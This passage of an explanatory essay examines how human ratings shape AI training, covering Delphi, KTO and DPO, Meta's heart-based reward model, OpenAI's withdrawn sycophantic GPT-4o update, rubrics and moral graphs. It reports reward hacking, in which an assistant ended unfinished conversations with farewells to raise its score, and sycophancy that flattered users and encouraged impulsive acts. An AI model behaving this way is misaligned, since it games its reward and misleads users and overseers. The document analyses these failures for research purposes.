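Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups by these descriptions. Two groups captured 60% of the useful information about raters in a dataset on toxic language and 51% in the opinion survey. Grouping captured much less for hate speech and moral judgements, perhaps because disagreement on those subjects doesn't split people into a few main camps. A developer who wants a separate assistant for each group should therefore group people by how they rate, and shouldn't expect to find such groups on every subject.

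Halpern and colleagues list other ways of using several reward models. An assistant can show a selection of views, combine them in one statement, let users pick, or draw a view at random in proportion to how many people hold it. They also warn that fitting an assistant to each user may narrow what that person reads and reinforce what they already think. In the political example, group A would get a partisan argument because its members already agree with it. Their approval is weak evidence that the reply served them well.

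The case for a single collective standard is strongest when a reply affects people other than the user. Whether an assistant should report tax fraud or help find a stranger's address shouldn't depend on the user's preferences. Tone, length and humour mostly concern the user alone, so a common standard for them makes users less satisfied and brings little benefit. Political questions fall in between, because a persuasive reply can please the user and also affect an election.

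A developer who stores every rating with a pseudonymous label for the rater can postpone much of this choice, recalculate the results under several rules and see which items' results change. In the example of the two replies, a developer who kept only the approval totals of 58 and 55 could no longer find out that the winning reply had received 35 rejections.

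## What training on ratings does to a model

Ratings affect users only after a developer trains a model on them. The developer can train a model to give verdicts as the raters did, or train an assistant directly to give more replies like those people marked as good and fewer like those they marked as bad. The most common method is to train a reward model on the ratings and then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

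### Models that imitate verdicts

Researchers build a model that gives moral verdicts by collecting short descriptions of actions along with people's judgements of them, training a language model on this data, and testing it on new descriptions. The everyday morality section of ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, includes only clear-cut situations, so each can have a single correct label.

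*Scruples* (2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether it is wrong. The dataset preserves disagreement by turning 626,714 judgements from forum members into shares for each anecdote, so a model can learn when opinion was split. But the median anecdote has only eight judgements, so the margin of error on an even split is about 35 percentage points, even if the commenters were a random sample of the forum.

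The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user types in a situation and Delphi answers with a short verdict. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced Delphi, describes a training set of 1.7 million judgements that the researchers took unchanged from existing datasets, including ETHICS. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the raters were mainly educated white Americans.

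On situations held back from training, Delphi matched the raters' verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But the comparison favours Delphi, because it had trained on verdicts from the same datasets and the other models had seen none. When the researchers put some examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on fewer than 2,000 examples, a thousandth of the full set. Much of the gap may therefore come from learning how these raters apply and phrase their verdicts.

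The public soon found situations that the test had missed. An article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements, and within days the website added a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with acts that may be illegal, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

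The 92.8% measures agreement with one group of raters on situations that researchers collected in the same way as the training data. If most of those raters share a prejudice, the prejudiced verdict counts as correct.

Jiang and colleagues based Delphi on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. This method appeals for AI because researchers impose fewer of their own values. Rawls later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgements, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a model like Delphi needs to be constrained by such principles. Somebody has to choose them, so the researchers' values again influence the model.

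### Training directly on good and bad marks

Delphi only judges actions, whereas an assistant has to write replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains an assistant on replies that are each marked *desirable* or *undesirable* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024). Neither KTO nor the main alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses a separate reward model, but DPO needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse.

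KTO uses two copies of the model. One stays fixed as a reference while training changes the other. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the method calculates

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the copy in training writes *y* in answer to *x*, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference. The copies start out identical, so r starts at 0. If training makes each of a reply's 100 words 10% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 14,000 times more likely, and r is 9.5.

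KTO compares r with z₀, which is the average of r over the replies that the changed copy now tends to write. It measures how far the model has drifted in general. The value of a reply is then

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if people marked it desirable

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people marked it undesirable

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at zero, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for desirable replies and λ_U for undesirable ones. These two values control how much each kind of mark counts.

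Suppose both λs are 1 and β is 0.1. Before training, every reply has a loss of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If r rises to 9.5 for one reply while z₀ is 2, the loss becomes 0.32 if people marked the reply desirable and 0.68 if they marked it undesirable. If z₀ had also risen to 9.5, the loss would still be 0.5, so a crude change that raises both numbers together doesn't reduce the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to learn what makes the good reply good. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing each prompt with a reply to a different prompt.

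KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO's reference point is z₀. The method only loosely resembles human psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the curve people apply to text almost certainly differs from the one for money. They also generally recommend giving desirable replies between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

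The advantage they claim over paired comparisons is mainly practical, because marks on single replies are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful. The λs can correct for a shortage of desirable or undesirable replies. With one desirable reply for every ten undesirable ones, a developer would set λ_D between 10 and 15 and λ_U to 1. Even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable replies, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO did better than one trained with DPO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to models that generate text by a different process, again because it needs no pairs.

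KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, the model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, compared with 40.0% for DPO, although the feedback came from an AI system. In another test, KTO used only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's replies to reference answers 63% of the time, and the DPO model's 60% of the time. The error margins of about 4 points overlap, so KTO did about as well as DPO with much less data.

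None of these results shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from users work as well as comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived most of their marks from existing comparisons, labelling the preferred reply in each pair desirable and the other undesirable. They describe this as naive, since a reply that was only slightly worse than the other may still be good. Users of real products also leave many good replies unmarked, so a developer who treated every unmarked reply as undesirable would train the model against those good replies.

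In KTO, the curve is nearly flat where r is far above or below z₀, so those examples hardly affect training. This protects the model from mislabelled replies, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it can also make the model ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. KTO might also discount a minority's unusual but sincere approval, because it can look the same as a labelling mistake.

When raters contradict each other, KTO with equal λs moves the model towards the reply that the majority prefers. DPO may leave the model still favouring the other reply. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer a reply that argues for one political party and 45 prefer a balanced one. With β at 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of the one-sided reply against the balanced one by (55/45)^(1/0.1), or about 7.4. If the original model was ten times more likely to write the balanced reply, it will still favour that reply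 after training. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as a weakness of DPO when data are noisy, but they admit that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They expect DPO to work better when data have little noise or contradiction.

### When a predictor becomes a target

For each reply, Meta's reward model outputs *p*, the probability of a heart. Its penalty during training is −log p when the user left a heart and −log(1 − p) when the user didn't. If the model predicts 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 with a heart and 0.22 without one, so the model learns to give high probabilities only to the kinds of reply that attract hearts.

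Han and colleagues found that the reward model's average scores for ten versions of the assistant closely predicted the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95. But they had not trained any of those versions to attract hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score will stay accurate once training pushes it up.

Part of the problem is ordinary error in the scores. Suppose a score is the sum of a reply's real value and an unrelated error, and the two vary by the same amount. If training picks the highest-scoring of four replies each time, the chosen reply will on average be 0.73 standard deviations above the mean in value, compared with 1.03 if training picked by value directly. Replies still improve, but by less than they would without the error.

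The outcome is worse when a model can raise its score without improving its replies. Sounding confident, writing more, or agreeing with the user is easier than being right more often. Raters who can't check an answer may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and in the replies they saw, it may well have been one. Training can then make the model sound more confident without making it more knowledgeable. The PRISM scores suggest that writing longer replies is another easy way to raise the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way the developer didn't intend.

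Meta's assistant raised its reward model score by saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often leave one as they end a pleasant conversation. The reward model could use this correlation to predict hearts without modelling its cause. When the researchers trained the assistant to raise the score, it began to end conversations that users had not finished. It answered one greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting, and a string of nonsense messages with repeated farewells.

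| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Length of replies | baseline | +1% | −2% |

A weight of 0.1 reduced reward hacking but did not remove it. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, where the model repeated its farewells. But the lower weight still produced more than half of the increase in "bye" seen at the higher weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

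The 9.7% gain in hearts at the lower weight is also uncertain, much more so than the 28% gain at the higher weight. Each version answered about a million prompts, and users left roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but this assumes that prompts are independent. A single user may send many prompts and leave several hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and could include zero.

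Users saw a more cheerful assistant. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it gave lower scores to proper refusals because people rarely leave a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward model, but the safety score still fell in both versions.

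Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. That link came from an assistant that had not been trained to collect hearts, so it may not hold for one that gets them by saying goodbye.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is harder to detect than saying goodbye too often, because the people it affects tend to like it. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

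OpenAI blames a combination of changes, including fresher data, greater use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. An invented example shows how three new reward signals can together favour flattery when none of them does so alone. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each new signal scores the flattering reply 0.4 points higher. If a developer adds one new signal with a weight of 0.15, leaving 0.85 for the main signal, the frank reply wins, because 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 is more than 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. If the developer adds all three at that weight, the main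 signal's weight falls to 0.55 and the flattering reply wins, because 3 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.18 is more than 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on user approval. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. These users liked the model, but a test that measures approval can't reveal that training has pushed a model too far towards winning approval. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

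In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up can record that a user enjoyed praise for a bad business plan, but not whether they regret it a year later.

The case is strong evidence that a signal based on one-word ratings can pass every routine check and still help produce a model that its developer has to withdraw. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no comparison of the update with and without the new signal.

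### What raters reward

Developers can look for such tendencies before training. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds them without a predefined list. The tool converts the two replies in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and learns 32 recurring kinds of difference. A language model then describes each difference in words, and the researchers estimate how much it changes a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

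They applied it to seven collections of comparisons after removing questions with objectively correct answers. LMArena is the current name of Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF is an early collection from Anthropic, and Community Alignment is Meta's five-country dataset.

| Collection | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
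| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Stays optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

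Several of these preferences would be risky to train on. Raters in HH-RLHF may have been right to prefer a useful answer to a vague one, but a model could learn from them never to admit doubt. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work that found more overconfidence in models trained on this collection. Raters seem to have marked down sustainability because it was irrelevant to the question, rather than out of hostility to the environment. Three-quarters of those raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still mark the subject down where it is relevant.

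The collections also contradict each other. Jokes raise a reply's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several collections, and the opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the model in ways nobody planned.

The tool can't show that a feature caused people's choices, but this matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because a model can pick up any feature that goes with approval. The features improve on guessing only about two-thirds as much as an ordinary reward model does. As a check, the researchers compared the features with reasons that some raters had written. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature that the tool had found in the pair of replies being rated, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

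Movva and colleagues then used the tool to repair a dataset. Many of the refusals that lost on LMArena had correctly turned down harmful requests, and voters had preferred a reply that complied. The researchers reversed the verdict in the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities didn't measurably decline. The researchers did not train an assistant with the reward model.

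The repair shows that developers can audit ratings, but it relied on a standard from outside the ratings. The researchers had decided that refusing harmful requests was correct and counted the voters as wrong. Few people will object to this when the requests involve violent crime, but reversing votes on abortion or political neutrality in the same way would replace the public's view with the developer's.

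### How raters and scales shape the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied who rated, what scale they used, and how disagreement was treated, and measured the effect on trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from an older model without safety filters, so that raters would see plenty of bad ones.

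Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. The researchers used DPO to train seven base models separately on each group's ratings, and the resulting models differed slightly. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings.

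These differences show that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, even when every group judges the same prompts and replies. They don't show that one group's judgement is better. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models, so a higher score for emotional awareness means that a model came closer to GPT-4o mini's standard for it. The researchers found 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts, but the experts' scores also reflect a point of view.

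Training on five-step ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-step scale and 0.198 for a two-option scale, which is 82% of the five-step reduction. Ali and colleagues conclude that five steps work 22% better than two, but nobody in the study gave a two-option rating. They derived those ratings from the five-step answers by merging the grades on each side and dropping everyone who had answered *neutral*. This removed data as well as detail, and people given only two options may not answer as the conversion assumes.

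For disagreement, they compared five ways of preparing the same toxicity ratings.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating worked 53% better than using the majority's. But the study had only 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies, and raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies. The method that kept only replies on which raters agreed probably had fewer than 300 to train on, so its poor result may have little to do with disagreement.

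Comparing the average with the first rater's rating is fairer, because both methods leave one label per reply. Averaging did much better, although it also hides disagreement. This is probably partly because averaging cancels out individual errors, which a majority vote among about three people on a five-step scale does badly. The experiment gives good reason not to discard minority ratings, but it doesn't show that including information about disagreement in the training data improves a model.

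### Keeping ratings in their place

Defenders of one-word ratings can accept all these failures and reply that no sensible developer trains on ratings alone. OpenAI still says thumbs data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who marks a reply *bad* because the code didn't run is reporting a fault they are well placed to notice.

The Ali experiment supports this defence where raters can judge well. People who read a short reply can usually tell whether it is insulting, and training on their ratings reduced toxicity whichever rating scale they used, even the crudest. KTO's results show that a good-or-bad label can carry enough information to improve a model if the rater is reliable.

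Developers can also limit how much a rating influences training. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights for the rating was effective at limiting reward hacking, although it meant giving up most of the gain in hearts. They suggest, but did not test, a stricter method that rewards hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A farewell would then earn a reward when the user was leaving but not in the middle of a conversation. To remove one shortcut, they made sure before training that the reward model hardly favoured longer or shorter replies, and the assistant's replies stayed about the same length.

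That precaution worked because the researchers already knew length could be a problem, but they had no reason to check for "bye". A cap or an audit protects against a fault only if something other than the rating can reveal that fault, as the helpfulness score did at Meta and the expert testers did at OpenAI. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy and to letting testers' impressions block a release even when user approval is high.

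Such a second measure is much harder to find for questions of value. If training on thumbs-up marks made an assistant agree with each user's politics, approval would rise and scores on mathematics and coding tests wouldn't fall. The developer would notice the problem only after deciding, for reasons other than the ratings, that an assistant shouldn't do this.

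## Asking raters for their reasons

A rater who has just marked a reply *bad* can often say what was wrong with it. Developers can collect some of this information by asking raters to score a list of criteria, having a chatbot interview them about what they value, or giving them a limited number of votes to divide among the issues they care about most. With all three methods, raters still give quick answers on their own, and software can still combine those answers.

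### Collecting criteria

In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI use the company's 2025 public survey to build *rubrics*, each a list of criteria for scoring replies to a single prompt.

After ranking the four replies to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that a reply might meet and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the reply should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only one rating, from the person who wrote it.

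Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side", and entries that were not criteria, such as "+1". This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and a serious discussion of whether people would work less. On average they did not want a one-sided verdict, or any hint that poorer people are lazy. A participant could have rated a reply *bad* for failing on any of these points.

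The researchers published two versions of the data. The full rubrics keep every usable criterion, including those that conflict. For the core rubrics, a language model rewrote each criterion as something a reply should do, merged duplicates, and looked for up to four highly rated criteria that were compatible. People reviewed the results. About 95% of prompts had four core criteria.

### Turning criteria into a score

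With the full rubric, each criterion that a reply satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The reply's score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum a reply could achieve. For example, a rubric for the question of which political party is better might have three criteria.

| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what each party stands for | 16 | +6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
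| Recommends one party | 16 | −4 | −4 × 2 = −8 |
| Cites sources | 1 | +9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |

The best possible reply explains both parties, recommends neither and cites sources, for a total of 21. A balanced reply without sources scores 12/21 = 0.57. A one-sided reply with sources scores (−8 + 9)/21 = 0.05.

The fourth root gives a lone author a lot of influence. Here, one person's wish for sources outweighs the view of 16 people that the assistant shouldn't recommend a party. If the rule multiplied by the number of raters instead of its fourth root, the one-sided reply would score (−64 + 9)/(96 + 9) = −0.52. The choice matters in practice because more than half of the criteria probably have a single rating. Participants saw six prepared criteria per prompt, and the average rubric has 15.4.

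The mean also hides disagreement, but the published data include the individual ratings, so a developer can check for it.

The core rubric is scored more simply, as the share of its criteria that the reply satisfies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubric often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to cover only those advantages, while others wanted it to discuss the effects on women. The core rubric requires the reply to mention gender equality and omits the request to keep to the question.

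Choosing "compatible" criteria also involves judgement. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, the core rubric required the assistant both to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people, including some who agree with that statement, would call it an opinion.

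### Testing the criteria on new replies

To test whether the criteria predict what people like, the researchers took 140 of the prompts and had a language model rewrite the reply that the crowd had ranked highest. For one version, the model rewrote the reply up to three times, working in another criterion each time. For a second version, it did the same number of rewrites but aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity. Then 982 people ranked the original and the two new versions. Of these, 685 had taken part in the first study and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries.

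Raters preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time. This held for both rubrics and for both returning and new participants. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into one order per prompt. The full rubric matched that order on 75% of pairs and the core rubric on 76%.

The second result is higher because averaging removes individual disagreement. If 65 of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B, a score that favours A matches the majority preference but only 65 of the individual choices. No score that gives the same answer for everyone could match more of those choices.

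Hitzig and colleagues also compare the score's success with how often two raters choose the same winner. This standard is easier to meet than it may seem. If raters split 65 to 35, two randomly chosen raters agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, so a score that always matched the majority's choice would beat that rate by about 10 points.

The two published results can be used to estimate how divided the raters were. Suppose the same share of people, p, took the majority side on every pair, and the score was right about the majority 75% of the time. It would then predict 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) of individual choices. Setting this equal to the published 61% gives p = 0.72, which means two raters would agree about 60% of the time. On this estimate, the score predicts a person's choice about as well as another rater's choice would. The estimate is rough because real splits vary from pair to pair.

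The result in the appendix is weaker. On the four original replies, the full rubric matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs, and the core rubric on 58%. Participants had written the criteria with those replies in front of them, and a method normally does better on the data it came from. The researchers say the studies are hard to compare, partly because the original replies had a wider range of scores. But they found that the score predicts choices best when the gap between two replies is large, so a wider range should have helped.

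The way the researchers made the new replies may explain the difference. Both rewrites were more polished than the original. If people liked the polish, and polished replies happened to satisfy more criteria, the score could get two of the three pairs right without capturing anyone's values. Comparing the two rewrites is most informative, because only one of them used the criteria, but the published averages combine that pair with the other two. The results of 61% and 58% may be more relevant to value questions, because the original replies were written to represent different viewpoints, whereas the new ones were all versions of a single reply.

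### What criteria are good for

Even a rubric that predicts choices only moderately well can help a developer see why one model scores higher than another. One prompt was a request for instructions on adopting a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. Two versions of GPT-5 refused. One also explained the possible criminal charges and pointed to the country's adoption authority, so it met all four core criteria, while the other met two. With only a ranking, the developer might have thought people preferred the longer reply. The developer can also remove a criterion they think is unreasonable and see whether the order of the models changes.

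Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating the score as a target, because a model could learn to write long replies that superficially meet every criterion. Other researchers do train on rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) describes about 110,000 that language models generated. After training on these, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored higher than GPT-5 on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Rubrics can therefore work as a training signal. But because language models wrote these criteria, the result doesn't show what the public wants or whether training on CoVal's criteria would produce a model that people prefer.

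### Interviews and value cards

CoVal's criteria apply to one prompt at a time. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, look for something more general by asking what people pay attention to when they choose. They define a value as a criterion that a person uses in making choices and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value by this definition, because it expresses what the person cares about in a friendship.

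The researchers recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, matching the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: whether a Christian girl should have an abortion, how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or which weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed them.

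People often began with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot asked about a time they had acted on it, or about someone they admired and what that person would notice when making a choice. It then wrote a *value card* with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% ended up with a card.

One woman began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asked about her life, and she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had since changed her mind and now turned to the Bible when making decisions. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

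She objected that she could not encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", although the study aimed to find values for a shared model. Her last answer was "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The interview had recovered her reason, but the chatbot thanked her and submitted the card without the condition she cared about.

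### Building a moral graph

The researchers then merged cards that seemed to express the same value, leaving 85. They connected these in a *moral graph*, a network in which each arrow points from a value to one that participants considered wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

They call value A wiser than value B if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B. This might be because A makes clear what was important about B, or because it balances B against something else that matters. For the homework question, participants considered igniting a child's curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity produces it more effectively. Participants found no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family life, which are different goods.

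Few people could make such comparisons without help, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moved from one value to another and explained what they had learned. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, answering *yes*, *no* or *not sure*. If most of those who judged a pair said yes, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. The final graph has 100 arrows.

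The researchers find the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. Each value passes most of its score along its outgoing arrows, so an arrow from a high-scoring value counts for more than one from a low-scoring value. Suppose three values each have an arrow to "discipline", and "discipline" has an arrow to "curiosity". Counting arrows puts "discipline" first by three to one. PageRank, with its usual settings, gives "curiosity" 0.38 and "discipline" 0.34, because "discipline" passes most of its score to "curiosity". A mistake in that one arrow would therefore change which value ranks first.

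### Results and objections

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The researchers also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, one of them on the abortion question. Participants rated the moral graph process higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. Some of that approval may be for the interview itself, since participants may feel they get more attention from a chatbot that asks about their lives for several minutes than from a list of statements.

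Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants picked cards from other questions 38.3% of the time and cards from their own question 38.2% of the time. However, software had chosen which cards to show partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, so the cards from other questions were more relevant than a random selection would have been.

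The biggest claim for the method is that it moves expertise up the rankings without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As the graph grew, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is a single example, and relevant experience doesn't always lead to the same value. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card had also considered an abortion but reached a different conclusion.

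Asking which value is *wiser* also creates problems. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move from one value to the other look like progress, and people tend to agree with a plausible suggestion. The researchers accept that a convincing story may sway participants, and that people may not have understood *wiser* as the researchers define it. They could have measured the story's influence by giving half the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If most people approved of both moves, the arrow would reflect the writing rather than the values.

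The method also lets a majority decide what counts as an improvement on someone else's faith. "Religious Adherence" ended up below "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. Some believers would see this as moral growth, and others as a retreat from obedience to God. Klingefjord and colleagues say that 89% of people with a less wise value endorsed the wiser one over their own. But they describe asking people whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and people can accept a vote as fair while still thinking the outcome wrong.

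The defence is that people learn from others, which averaging everyone's current views ignores. A new parent may learn that a child obeys more readily when a rule makes sense, and no longer want the assistant to recommend strictness for its own sake. The argument works well for advice about homework, where most people share the goal, but is less convincing on abortion, where they often don't. The researchers expect some conflicts to have no balancing value, and left out about 4% of cases for this reason. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody knew whether users would prefer such a model.

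### Paying for stronger answers

Criteria and interviews recover reasons, but a developer who mainly wants to know how strongly people feel can use cheaper methods. When asked directly how strongly they feel, people give up nothing by giving a strong answer. CoVal's participants could give every criterion a 10, just as many PRISM participants put almost every slider near the top.

In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes for or against a proposal uses v² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. Each additional vote uses more credits than the last, which encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue. For example, someone who has 100 credits and cares about two issues in the ratio 3 to 4 gets the most value from 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which use 36 + 64 = 100 credits.

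*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) compares quadratic voting with cumulative voting, in which people also divide a budget among options but every vote costs the same. At a flat price, the same person would get the most value by spending the whole budget on the second issue, and the developer would learn nothing about the first. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Lalley and Weyl proved that quadratic pricing is the only pricing rule of its kind that leads to the best total outcome, provided everyone agrees on the chance that one more vote will change the result. The paper adds that nobody had yet rigorously compared the method with more established voting systems. Survey votes usually decide nothing, so the proof doesn't apply directly and the method needs evidence from how people behave.

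In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage, and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. One group answered on a seven-step scale from strong opposition to strong support. A second group used the same scale and also said how important each issue was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies.

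The researchers then gave people chances to act on their opinions, because a good measure of intensity should separate people who act from people who only hold an opinion. Participants could promise part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, to campaign groups on either side of gun control or immigration. Four months later, a smaller group could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

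The ordinary scale did this reasonably well, but many people chose its extreme answers whether or not they later gave money. Votes did better. The difference in donations to gun groups between people at opposite ends of the measure was 0.59 standard deviations larger with votes than with the scale. For the later tasks, the estimated relationships were at least twice as strong with votes as with the scale, but much less certain because fewer people took part. Adding the question about importance strengthened these relationships by at most half, and the researchers could not distinguish this improvement from chance.

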